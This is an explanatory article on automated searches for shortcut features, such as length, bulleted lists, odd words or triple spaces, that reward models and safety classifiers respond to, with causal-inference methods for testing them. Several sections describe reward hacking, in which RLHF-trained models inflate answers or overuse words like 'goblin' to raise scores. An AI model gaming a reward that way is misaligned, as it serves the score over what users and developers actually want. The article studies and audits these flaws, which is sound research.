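# Automated discovery of proxy features that reward models and classifiers exploit

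## What a learned shortcut is, and the causal terms needed to find one

Reward models and safety classifiers are neural networks that take in text and return a number. A reward model rates how good a response is, and developers use the rating to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and a service may block text that scores above a threshold. Both usually learn their scoring rules from labelled examples, and those rules can rely on features that happened to accompany the right label, such as length, a bulleted layout or a particular word. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, a spurious feature or a proxy feature. Automated discovery uses a program to search for shortcuts among hundreds or thousands of candidates, instead of the few that somebody already suspected.

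### How the two kinds of model learn

A reward model is trained on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more responses each and a record of which response a person or an AI judge preferred. The model is usually built from a language model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. Developers take an already fine-tuned language model, keep the network that turns a prompt and a response into a long vector of numbers, and attach a single linear layer that turns the vector into one score, r.

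No label gives the correct score for a single response. The labels only compare, so training needs a rule that converts two scores into a probability of preference. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

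Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a political opinion does not mean that the recipe is the better answer.

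Training a safety classifier is simpler. Each text has a label, such as toxic or not toxic, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used CivilComments, a public toxicity dataset with about 269,000 training examples. Detectors of malicious prompts, which are written to make an AI system ignore its instructions, can also learn from labelled examples.

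### How a shortcut gets into the score

Neither kind of loss has a term for the reasons behind a label. Anything that helps predict the label lowers the loss, and length is the best-documented case. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the preferred answer was also the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three preference datasets. In the dataset with the 63.1% rate, a model that has learned only to measure length, and nothing about content, could score the longer answer 0.54 points above the shorter one in every pair. It would then predict a 63.1% chance that the longer answer is preferred, and its average loss would be 0.658, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives all answers the same score.

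The trained models relied on length far more than the data would suggest. In the dataset with the weakest length imbalance, 55.7%, Singhal and colleagues sampled sets of eight answers to the same prompt and found an average correlation of 0.72 between length and reward. They also tracked individual pairs through training and found that the model kept scoring the two answers in most pairs about equally. When it scored one clearly higher, correctly or not, that answer tended to be the longer one.

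In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on bulleted lists. They removed every example with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two responses were identical except for the list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then added pairs in which the list version was labeled as preferred. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. Because the researchers controlled the data, there is little doubt that the added pairs caused the preference.

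Ordinary preference data contain the same kind of imbalance. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models. Where only one of the two responses used a list, annotators had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to add structure, the models they tested favoured the structured version in 89.5% of cases. Human judges who saw such pairs mostly agreed with the models, disagreeing about 15% of the time, the lowest rate among the five features studied.

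A shortcut is a feature that changes a model's score even though the developers don't want the model to judge it. Experiments can settle the causal question of whether the feature changes the score, but whether the model should judge it is a decision about the model's purpose, which can go either way for the same feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model gave lists higher scores on how-to questions but showed no such preference on a broad mix of prompts. Numbered steps help someone fix a tap, so one could fairly call the preference on how-to questions good judgement.

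*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines a reward model as relying on shortcuts when it ranks responses well on data like its training data, but much worse on data where the shortcut no longer correlates with the preferred response. This drop in accuracy is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which feature caused it.

An imbalance in the data can suggest a shortcut, but finding out whether a model uses it requires testing the model. In one task that Ravuru and Srivastava studied, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training set, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To see whether classifiers relied on such features, they trained two networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data and edited suspected features out of the text. BERT depended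 on nine of ten features, and RoBERTa on only six. On a sentiment task, none of the features that had passed the statistical tests affected the model's output.

### Why a flaw in the score matters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score high, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Using a shortcut is often the easiest way to raise the score. On one question-answering dataset, Singhal and colleagues found that the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) during this training. Only about 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. They also trained a model with length as the only reward. It beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the model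 trained on the learned reward. The researchers concede that the simulated judges may favour long answers, but a learned reward ought to outperform a length reward by a wider margin.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that signal favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The increase also spread to responses without the personality, where the reward had never applied.

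A shortcut in a safety classifier causes errors without further training. If the classifier reacts to a trigger word, it flags harmless text that contains the word and may pass harmful text that lacks it.

### From lists of known biases to automated search

Developers first dealt with known shortcuts one at a time. They built separate tests or corrections for length, formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the user believes). Benchmarks still largely test for individual known shortcuts. Those in *BiasReducer* (2026) cover length, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, sycophancy, and a few qualities such as an authoritative or assertive tone.

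A correction addresses only the biases that someone thought to name, an objection Yang and colleagues raise against most earlier methods. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, which did not include list formatting. The original model scored the list version higher in 68.5% of pairs, and the retrained model did so in 84%.

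Corrections can also overshoot or cause a different problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, most of them near the top of the field, and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. Several newer models penalised length so heavily that they ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The study also found two biases that earlier work had not described, one towards an answer's position and one towards the writing style of particular language models. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during RLHF, which made answers shorter but also overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out new problems of this kind.

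Some shortcuts are too odd for anyone to have listed in advance, such as "goblin" or triple spaces between words. Wang and colleagues' automated search found that a leading reward model often rewards the triple spaces. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied a dataset with responses from 21 language models and found that which model wrote a response was the strongest determinant of how their reward models performed. *RewardExplainer* (2026), another automated method, identified six suspected mechanisms, including prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that models trained on millions of human judgements can learn behaviours their developers do not fully understand.

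A program can propose hundreds of candidates like these. Many will correlate with high reward without causing it. Separating them from the ones that do cause it requires some terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that epidemiologists use for the same problem.

### The causal roles, with bulleted lists as the example

Suppose answers with bulleted lists get higher rewards, on average, than answers in prose. Does the list raise the reward? In the diagrams below, an arrow from A to B means changing A would change B.

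The *treatment* is the variable whose effect is in question, here whether the answer uses a list. The *outcome* is the variable it may affect, here the reward. The suspected shortcut is the arrow between them:

list → reward

A *confounder* is a common cause of treatment and outcome, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. The type of question is a likely one. How-to questions invite lists, and they may also draw higher scores whatever the layout, since Bradley–Terry training leaves the general level of the score free to differ between prompts:

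list ← how-to question → reward

In a hypothetical dataset, 100 answers to how-to questions each have a reward of 3, and 80 of them are lists. Another 100 answers to opinion questions each have a reward of 1, and 20 of them are lists. The lists average 2.6 and the prose answers 1.4, a gap of 1.2 points that comes entirely from the type of question rather than the layout.

*Adjustment* removes such a gap by comparing treated and untreated cases that are alike on chosen covariates (other measured variables). Here that means comparing lists with prose among how-to questions, doing the same among opinion questions, and averaging the two differences. Both are zero, so the adjusted difference is zero:

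how-to question (held fixed); list → reward?

A *mediator* lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Turning prose into bullets often adds words, and if the reward model scores length, some of the list's effect travels through it:

list → length → reward

Adjusting for length would remove the part of the list's effect that passes through length and leave the rest. Singhal and colleagues' comparison of similar-length answers used this approach, with RLHF as the treatment. Whether to adjust depends on the question and on the direction of causation. If a writer uses bullets because the answer is already long, length comes before the list and acts as a confounder, although the word counts look the same in both cases.

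A *collider* is a variable that two others both cause. Say a developer saves an answer for review if it uses a list or if it scores high:

list → saved for review ← reward

Every saved prose answer has a high score, so an audit of only the saved answers would make lists look worse than they are.

An *instrument* affects the treatment and reaches the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model that writes the answers gets a hidden instruction to use bullets, and the reward model never sees the instruction:

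coin toss → list → reward

The coin toss is no longer an instrument if the instruction also changes something else that the reward model scores, such as how formal the writing is. Even a valid instrument is a poor variable to adjust for, because holding it fixed can increase the error from an unmeasured confounder.

In statistical testing, the *null hypothesis* is the claim that there is no effect, here that lists and prose get the same reward on average. A test calculates how surprising the data would be if this claim were true.

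The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data. A p-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce such a difference in about 3% of repeated samples, not that the null hypothesis has a 3% probability of being true.

In the example of the 200 answers, a test on the pooled data would return a very small p-value even though the list had no effect on the score.

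## Deciding what the search has to show

An audit that reports a shortcut may have shown an association, a response, or a defect. An association means that the feature accompanies a particular label in the training data. A response means that the trained model changes its score when the feature changes. A defect is a response that the developer does not want. Audits often merge these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

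### Association and response

Let W be 1 when a text has the candidate feature and 0 when it doesn't, and let L be the label. Ravuru and Srivastava define an association as a difference between the frequency of a label among texts with the feature and its frequency overall:

P(L = l | W = 1) ≠ P(L = l)

In preference data, the label records which response won. Among pairs where only one response has the feature, that response should win about half the time if the feature is not associated with winning. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, responses with lists won 65.5% of such pairs, so lists are associated with winning.

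A response concerns the model's score. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Let y(1) be a version of the response with the feature, and y(0) a version without it that is otherwise identical. The model responds to the feature, on average, if

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))] ≠ 0

where E stands for the mean over all the texts of interest. For a safety classifier, R is the estimated probability of harm.

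A gap in average score between texts with and without the feature does not show that the model responds to the feature, because a confounder may have caused the gap. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give the example of negative texts that also have more typos, which could score lower even if sentiment had no effect on the reward.

A feature can be strongly associated with a label without a model responding to it. In the contradiction task that Ravuru and Srivastava studied, one candidate feature was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it.

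A reward model's response to a feature can also come from something other than the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preferences. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Because both sets of models were trained on the same pairs, associations in those pairs cannot explain the difference.

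| | The model responds | The model does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Association in the data | Jargon: annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one had it, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured jargon far more than human judges did | "Always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", in both of Ravuru and Srivastava's classifiers |
| No association that accounts for a response | Words such as "freedom" and "love", which Christian and colleagues' models ranked differently after training on the same preferences | Lists, in the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on data without any lists (it scored the list version higher 51% of the time) |

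In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, for example, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) combine the claims. They studied reward models that score each step of a maths solution. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as many features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more or less active in steps marked as "reward hacking" (wrong but highly scored) than in normal steps, and treated those that passed a t-test as confounders. The t-test establishes that a feature is associated with highly scored errors. The judgement that something is a defect is made earlier, when somebody marks a step as reward hacking. The only evidence that the reward model responds to the selected features comes from a later experiment, in which changing them reduced reward hacking and changing random features had little effect.

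Their causal diagram treats style as a common cause of the reasoning and its score. That is plausible for annotators' scores, since annotators may have favoured a certain style. However, a trained reward model computes its score from the text alone, which includes the style.

### From one treatment to hundreds

Epidemiologists usually start with one treatment and one outcome. They might ask whether a drug prevents strokes, with hundreds of covariates available from patient records. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, review the methods for choosing which covariates to adjust for. A set of covariates C is sufficient if, among patients who are alike on C, who took the drug is unrelated to how each patient would have fared with it or without it. There must also be overlap, meaning that every such group has some chance of containing both treated and untreated patients:

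0 < P(W = 1 | C) < 1

If both conditions hold, adjusting for C gives the average effect. Researchers cannot confirm from observational data alone that C is sufficient, so they have to argue for it from what they know about the causes.

A shortcut search tests each of perhaps 500 candidate features as the treatment, with the other 499 as possible covariates. Guo and colleagues consider only covariates that precede the treatment. A prompt's topic precedes the response, but the response's length, layout and tone are produced together, and it is often unclear which influenced which.

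The outcome can be either the human label or the model's score, and the choice changes the problem:

| | Epidemiology | Search with the human label | Search with the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | One, such as a drug | Each candidate feature in turn | Each candidate feature in turn |
| Causes of the outcome outside the data | Usually many | The annotator's knowledge, attention and instructions | None, once the prompt and text are known |
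| Outcome under the other treatment | Unobservable | Requires new annotations | Computable from an edited text |
| What an effect would show | The drug changes health | The feature sways annotators | The feature changes the score |

A search that uses human labels can find a problem before anyone trains a model, but it cannot show what a particular model learned. If the search uses the model's score instead, an auditor can change one feature of a text and score it again. This test is less reliable if the edit also changes other features. Confounding remains a problem when comparing unedited texts because, for example, lists tend to appear in answers to how-to questions.

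### Choosing which effect to estimate

The *average treatment effect* is the mean change in score if every text went from lacking the feature to having it. Reber and colleagues distinguish it from two narrower averages:

effect on the treated = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) | W = 1]

effect on the untreated = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) | W = 0]

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers use lists, mostly in how-to guides. Turning those lists into prose would lower their scores by 2 points on average, so the effect on the treated is 2. Adding lists to the 800 prose answers would raise their scores by 0.1 on average, so the effect on the untreated is 0.1. The average treatment effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48. All three figures are correct, but hardly any answer's score would change by about 0.48. The gap was similarly large in the reward model that Wang and colleagues audited, where the average effect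 of a list was 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts and 2.30 on how-to questions.

The effect on the untreated is the most relevant to RLHF. If a language model starts out writing prose, this effect measures how much reward it could gain by switching to lists. The effect on the treated is useful for investigating complaints about existing decisions, such as when a toxicity filter blocks harmless posts that mention a religion. It measures how far the scores of those posts would fall without the mention. The average treatment effect describes how the reward model or classifier behaves over a whole population of texts, so its meaning depends on which population is chosen.

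Published audits measure different effects, usually without highlighting the difference. Ravuru and Srivastava removed a feature from texts that had it, which measures the effect on the treated. Wang and colleagues rewrote each sampled response both with and without the feature, which comes closer to the average treatment effect for their chosen prompts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the version with more of the feature scored higher. That count can favor the feature even when the average score falls. If a feature raises nine out of ten scores by 0.1 and lowers the other by 2, the version with more of it scores higher in 90% of comparisons, but the mean change is −0.11.

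The wording of the edit also determines what the treatment is. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are different instructions and so produce different treatments. (Their own estimator rewrites each text twice to cancel side effects.)

The same issue complicates Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that removing sentiment words barely changed a sentiment classifier's output. They argue that such words correlate with the label because the task measures sentiment. That explains the correlation but not the small effect of removing the words, since a sentiment classifier that ignored them could hardly work. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the classifier more likely treated the replacement wording much like the original.

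### Why text is awkward to adjust for

Adjusting for other features requires texts that differ only in the feature being tested, and most collections contain few of them. A bulleted list also has line breaks and short phrases, and some combinations, such as a ten-step list in a five-word answer, never occur. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about 1.05 million combinations, roughly four times the number of training examples in CivilComments. If a combination of the other features appears only with the tested feature or only without it, there is nothing to compare it with, so any estimate of the tested feature's effect there is an extrapolation.

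Features that occur together also make the results of edits harder to interpret. When a text contained several suspected features, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them together and treated the resulting change as an upper bound on each feature's contribution. All ten of their toxicity features passed this test, but one failed for BERT when they removed one feature at a time and kept the others.

Adjusting for the entire text doesn't solve the problem of confounders, because the text determines whether it contains a list. The probability of treatment given the text is therefore always 0 or 1, and overlap fails. If the outcome is a model's score, the prompt and text determine that too, which leaves no variation to compare.

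Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way round this. They call the violation apparent because only part of the text carries confounding information, and the rest can go. Their example is the effect of a polite email on how soon a reply comes:

1. Train a language model to make two predictions from each email, one of the outcome if the email is polite and one of the outcome if it is rude.
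2. Keep only those two numbers as covariates. They preserve what matters for the outcome and drop wording that merely marks the email as polite.
3. Estimate the probability that an email is polite from the two numbers. This can now lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the researcher can check whether it does.
4. Combine the predictions and the probability into one estimate.

The result is a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of politeness with the other relevant parts of the text held fixed. Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Their 95% confidence intervals contained it in only 57% to 87% of runs, depending on the setting, but intervals that relied on the outcome predictions alone contained it in at most 2%.

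They also applied the method to complaints filed with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than rude ones to get a response within 15 days, but the adjusted estimate was that politeness made a timely response 20 points more likely. Nobody knows the true effect, and the simulations suggest that the interval around the 20 points is too narrow, but the unadjusted comparison may well have had the wrong sign.

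The method is most useful for human labels, which are expensive to collect again. For a model's score, editing the text and scoring it again avoids much of the extrapolation.

### When to screen before editing

An auditor who can edit and rescore any text can reasonably skip observational data when there are only a dozen candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates with 200 edits each would take 200,000 edits, all of which need checking and some of which need several attempts. With that many candidates, the auditor can first score 5,000 existing texts once, which provides outcome data for every candidate that occurs in them, and then make edits only for the candidates that look promising.

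Ravuru and Srivastava's screen uses texts in which the candidate feature does not match the correct label. For "never", these are sentence pairs that contain the word but do not contradict each other. If the classifier predicts a contradiction more often for these pairs than for pairs without the word, the candidate feature goes on to the editing stage.

Screening also works before there is a model to test. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference data, without a target model. Apologetic refusals in its safety portion had an odds ratio of 161, while none of 95 candidates passed in the portion on following precise instructions. A developer can use such findings to locate data that need repair, but they don't show what any reward model would learn.

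Some features, such as topic, are too entangled with the content to edit. Wang and colleagues steered their search away from features that would require major changes to a response. Observational comparison may be the only option for such features.

Screening works poorly for features that rarely occur. Wang and colleagues' search found triple spaces through a single response with a typo. The program proposed spelling errors, which lowered the reward, then repeated words, which lowered it further, and then extra spaces, which raised it. Ordinary answers contain almost no triple spaces, so a screen would have had almost nothing to compare. A screen should also be lenient, because confounding can reverse the sign of a gap. In the complaints data, keeping only features with a positive raw gap would have excluded politeness.

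### Who decides that a response is a defect

Somebody has to decide what a reward model's score is for, because no amount of preference data can settle whether the model's response to a feature is a defect. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators who each weigh a different set of qualities, and shows how to recover the qualities they all share. The proof has to assume that the annotators share no spurious feature. If they all liked lists, their labels would give no way to distinguish that liking from their regard for accuracy.

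Human raters are the obvious standard when the aim is to match human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 edited pairs per feature and found that the reward models and AI judges they tested disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. But people can like things that a developer wants to avoid. The raters chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. When the researchers trained the models against sycophancy, disagreement with the raters rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which is worse by the raters' standard but might be an improvement for a developer who wants less flattery.

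A stronger language model is cheaper than human raters and can judge thousands of pairs. Wang and colleagues call a feature a bias if it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. This definition covers only features that raise the score, so the search would have to treat an excessive penalty on length as a preference for brevity. They also removed by hand any candidates that people would not object to.

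Some of the surviving biases are debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to users distressed by a conspiracy theory, or adding a checklist for reporting misconduct to the platform or the police. The tests show that the reward model and the judge disagree about these features, and one could side with the reward model. AI judges also have shortcuts. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, so they would be poor judges of whether sycophancy is a defect.

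A written specification lets the developer decide in advance which behaviours are undesirable, but somebody still has to apply it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences that Gemma gave with Anthropic's constitution for Claude as guidance. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. The researchers then fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive positive weights, so the data determined only how much each behaviour counted. This works for behaviours that someone has written down, but a specification is unlikely to mention features such as triple spaces.

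For known features, it is best to settle the direction in a specification, along with the prompts it applies to. For unexpected ones, a model judge can sort the candidates, but people should read the edited pairs before anyone calls the result a defect. It also helps to compare the size of the model's response to the feature with its response to something it is supposed to judge, such as correctness. A slight preference for short answers may be harmless, but one strong enough to outweigh correctness would be hard to defend under any specification.

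## Building the list of candidate features

An audit can only test the features on its list, so the way auditors build the list limits what they can find. They can count words, ask a language model for suggestions, or train a sparse autoencoder and name the features it learns.

| Source | Input | Procedure | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | Texts with labels or scores | Compare how often each word occurs under each label | A ranking of words and phrases | Layout, tone and anything else that no particular word marks |
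| Language-model proposals | A sample of texts, sometimes with scores or known errors | Ask a model which patterns it sees | Descriptions in plain language | Features that are rare in the sample or that seem implausible to the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Vectors that represent the texts | Learn a fixed number of features, then ask a language model to name them | Numerical features with approximate names | Rare features and those that barely change the vectors |

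### Counting words and phrases

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, l) = log₂ [ P(w, l) / (P(w) × P(l)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments, of which 2,000 are toxic. The word "immigrant" occurs in 100 comments, and 60 of those are toxic. The word and the toxic label therefore occur together in 0.6% of comments. If they were independent, they would occur together in 1% × 20% = 0.2% of comments. The observed rate is three times the expected rate, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

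PMI overrates rare words. A misspelling that occurs in two comments, both toxic, has a PMI of log₂ 5 = 2.32, even though two random comments have a 4% chance of both being toxic. A large dataset has thousands of such words, and many will reach the top of the ranking by luck. Auditors can set a minimum count, or they can multiply the PMI by P(w, l), which gives a score of 0.0095 for "immigrant" and 0.0005 for the misspelling.

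Counting covers every word in the dataset, so it can find a word like "goblin" that nobody would have suggested. It misses a bulleted layout unless somebody has turned bullets into countable symbols. It can also miss a hedging tone, which is spread across dozens of words that may each be too rare to stand out.

Auditors can also find candidate features for a reward model without a dataset, by scoring every token in a vocabulary as a one-word answer. Christian and colleagues used data from an earlier search of this kind to reproduce their finding about Llama and Gemma. However, a word that scores well alone may not raise the score of a full answer.

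### What a language model sees before it proposes

Language models can propose features that word counts would miss, such as answering a question with another question. Their proposals depend heavily on what the auditor shows them.

Ravuru and Srivastava gave their proposer small batches of unlabeled texts and asked for surface patterns that the task did not logically require. Without the labels, the proposer could not fit its suggestions to chance patterns in them, so the researchers could use the same texts for the statistical tests. But many suggestions will have nothing to do with the label. A pattern that occurs once in a thousand texts is also easy to miss in a small batch.

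Showing the proposer the reward model's scores makes its suggestions more relevant. *RewardExplainer* gives the proposer two responses to the same prompt, tells it which one scored higher, and asks for behaviours that might explain the gap. But two responses differ in many ways, and a language model can find a plausible explanation for almost any gap. *RewardExplainer* therefore tests whether adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers its score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. After smaller models were trained on which suggestions had passed and which had failed, 38% to 48% of their suggestions passed.

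A suggestion can pass both tests and still describe something the reward model should reward, such as giving concrete details. A proposer that is given the scores will also tend to pick features that happen to separate the responses it was shown, so its suggestions need testing on new texts.

Showing the proposer only the model's errors directs it towards defects, but this requires knowing the right answers and gives the proposer nothing to compare the errors with. If the model chose the longer answer in 70% of its errors, length looks suspicious, but the model may have done the same in 70% of its correct decisions. The proposer will also probably miss a shortcut that nearly always leads to the right answer in the sample, because such a shortcut produces few errors.

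Auditors can also have the proposer refine its suggestions over several rounds based on earlier failures, as Wang and colleagues did.

### BiasScope, a search that starts from errors

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built a search for biases in AI judges, which are language models that compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers use them for much the same purposes as reward models. The search has a discovery phase (steps 1 to 5) and a validation phase (step 6):

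1. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each of 2,985 pairs so that it appeals to a known bias. It draws the bias at random from a library that starts with seven, including length, appeals to authority and emotional tone. The rewrite has to keep the original conclusion.
2. The judge compares the better answer with the rewritten one and explains its choice. Only the pairs it gets wrong go on to the next step.
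3. The judge explains its mistaken reasoning again, in more depth.
4. The teacher reads the question, the answers and the explanations. It decides whether a cognitive bias caused the error and, if so, names and defines the bias.
5. The teacher merges biases that it considers similar and drops those already in the library.
6. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge makes more errors than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the library.
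7. The cycle starts again with the larger library, for at most four rounds.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven judges and validated 14 to 48 biases in each. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number fell from 48 for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. Rewriting answers to suit the validated biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The extra explanation in step 3 raised the number of biases only slightly, from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

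The number of biases the search validates depends on the teacher as well as the judge, so it can't be read as the number of biases the judge has. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the search validated 29 biases when the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B, 19 when it was GPT-OSS-120B and 9 when it was GPT-OSS-20B.

The validation step is also lenient, because a candidate passes if it increases errors at all, with no significance test. For the judge Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" passed with an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 36.7% on the original pairs, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. In later rounds, the error rate on the original pairs was also 37.1%. Other candidates had much larger effects, such as "elaboration bias", which raised the error rate to 46.8%.

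Even a large increase in error rate may not come from the named bias, since a rewrite by a stronger model could make a wrong answer more convincing in general. Lai and colleagues did not compare the biased rewrites with neutral ones, but they did check length, using a different set of pairs. Llama's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4% with the rewritten answers, then fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut those answers to roughly their original length. They conclude that length is not the main cause, because answers rewritten only to be longer, and then cut, produced no increase. But cutting the extra text removed most of the increase. It also removed the end of each answer, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of the lost content.

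The term "cognitive bias" in the step 4 prompt probably shaped the list too. Many of the results are familiar from psychology, such as confirmation bias, hindsight bias and moral licensing. Some are not features of a text. "Numerical bias" is defined partly as a tendency to make errors in calculations. When Lai and colleagues started the library with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, the search still found mostly cognitive ones. They suggest that the judges are largely unaffected by social biases, but the teacher might have missed social biases because it was prompted to find cognitive ones.

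Some of the findings carry over to other models. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in the smallest judge to build a harder version of JudgeBench, and GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%. They kept only rewritten pairs that misled another model, Qwen3-32B, so the increase is larger than it would be for an unselected set.

### Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Song and colleagues applied to their reward models, finds features without anyone proposing them. A language model then reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and describes what those texts have in common.

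In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference data. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's vector from the other's. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active per pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does.

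GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs of responses with large values for that feature. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which response in each pair fitted the description better. The researchers kept a feature if these marks correlated significantly with its values. They then estimated how each feature related to the human choice, holding the difference in word count fixed.

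The study covered seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. On LMArena, where users choose between chatbots' answers, Markdown formatting was associated with a 19-point higher win rate and refusing the request with a 31-point lower one. Many of the refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. Preferences also conflicted between datasets, as Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them.

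In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate. About three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these data could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

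Movva and colleagues present their features as correlates of human choices, not causes, but they did show that one of them, refusal, matters for training. They reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores held steady.

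The 32 features achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting human choices. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on HH-RLHF probably relies on much that the list leaves out. The researchers had also removed maths and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Triple spaces would be hard for this method to find, since they are rare and probably barely change an embedding.

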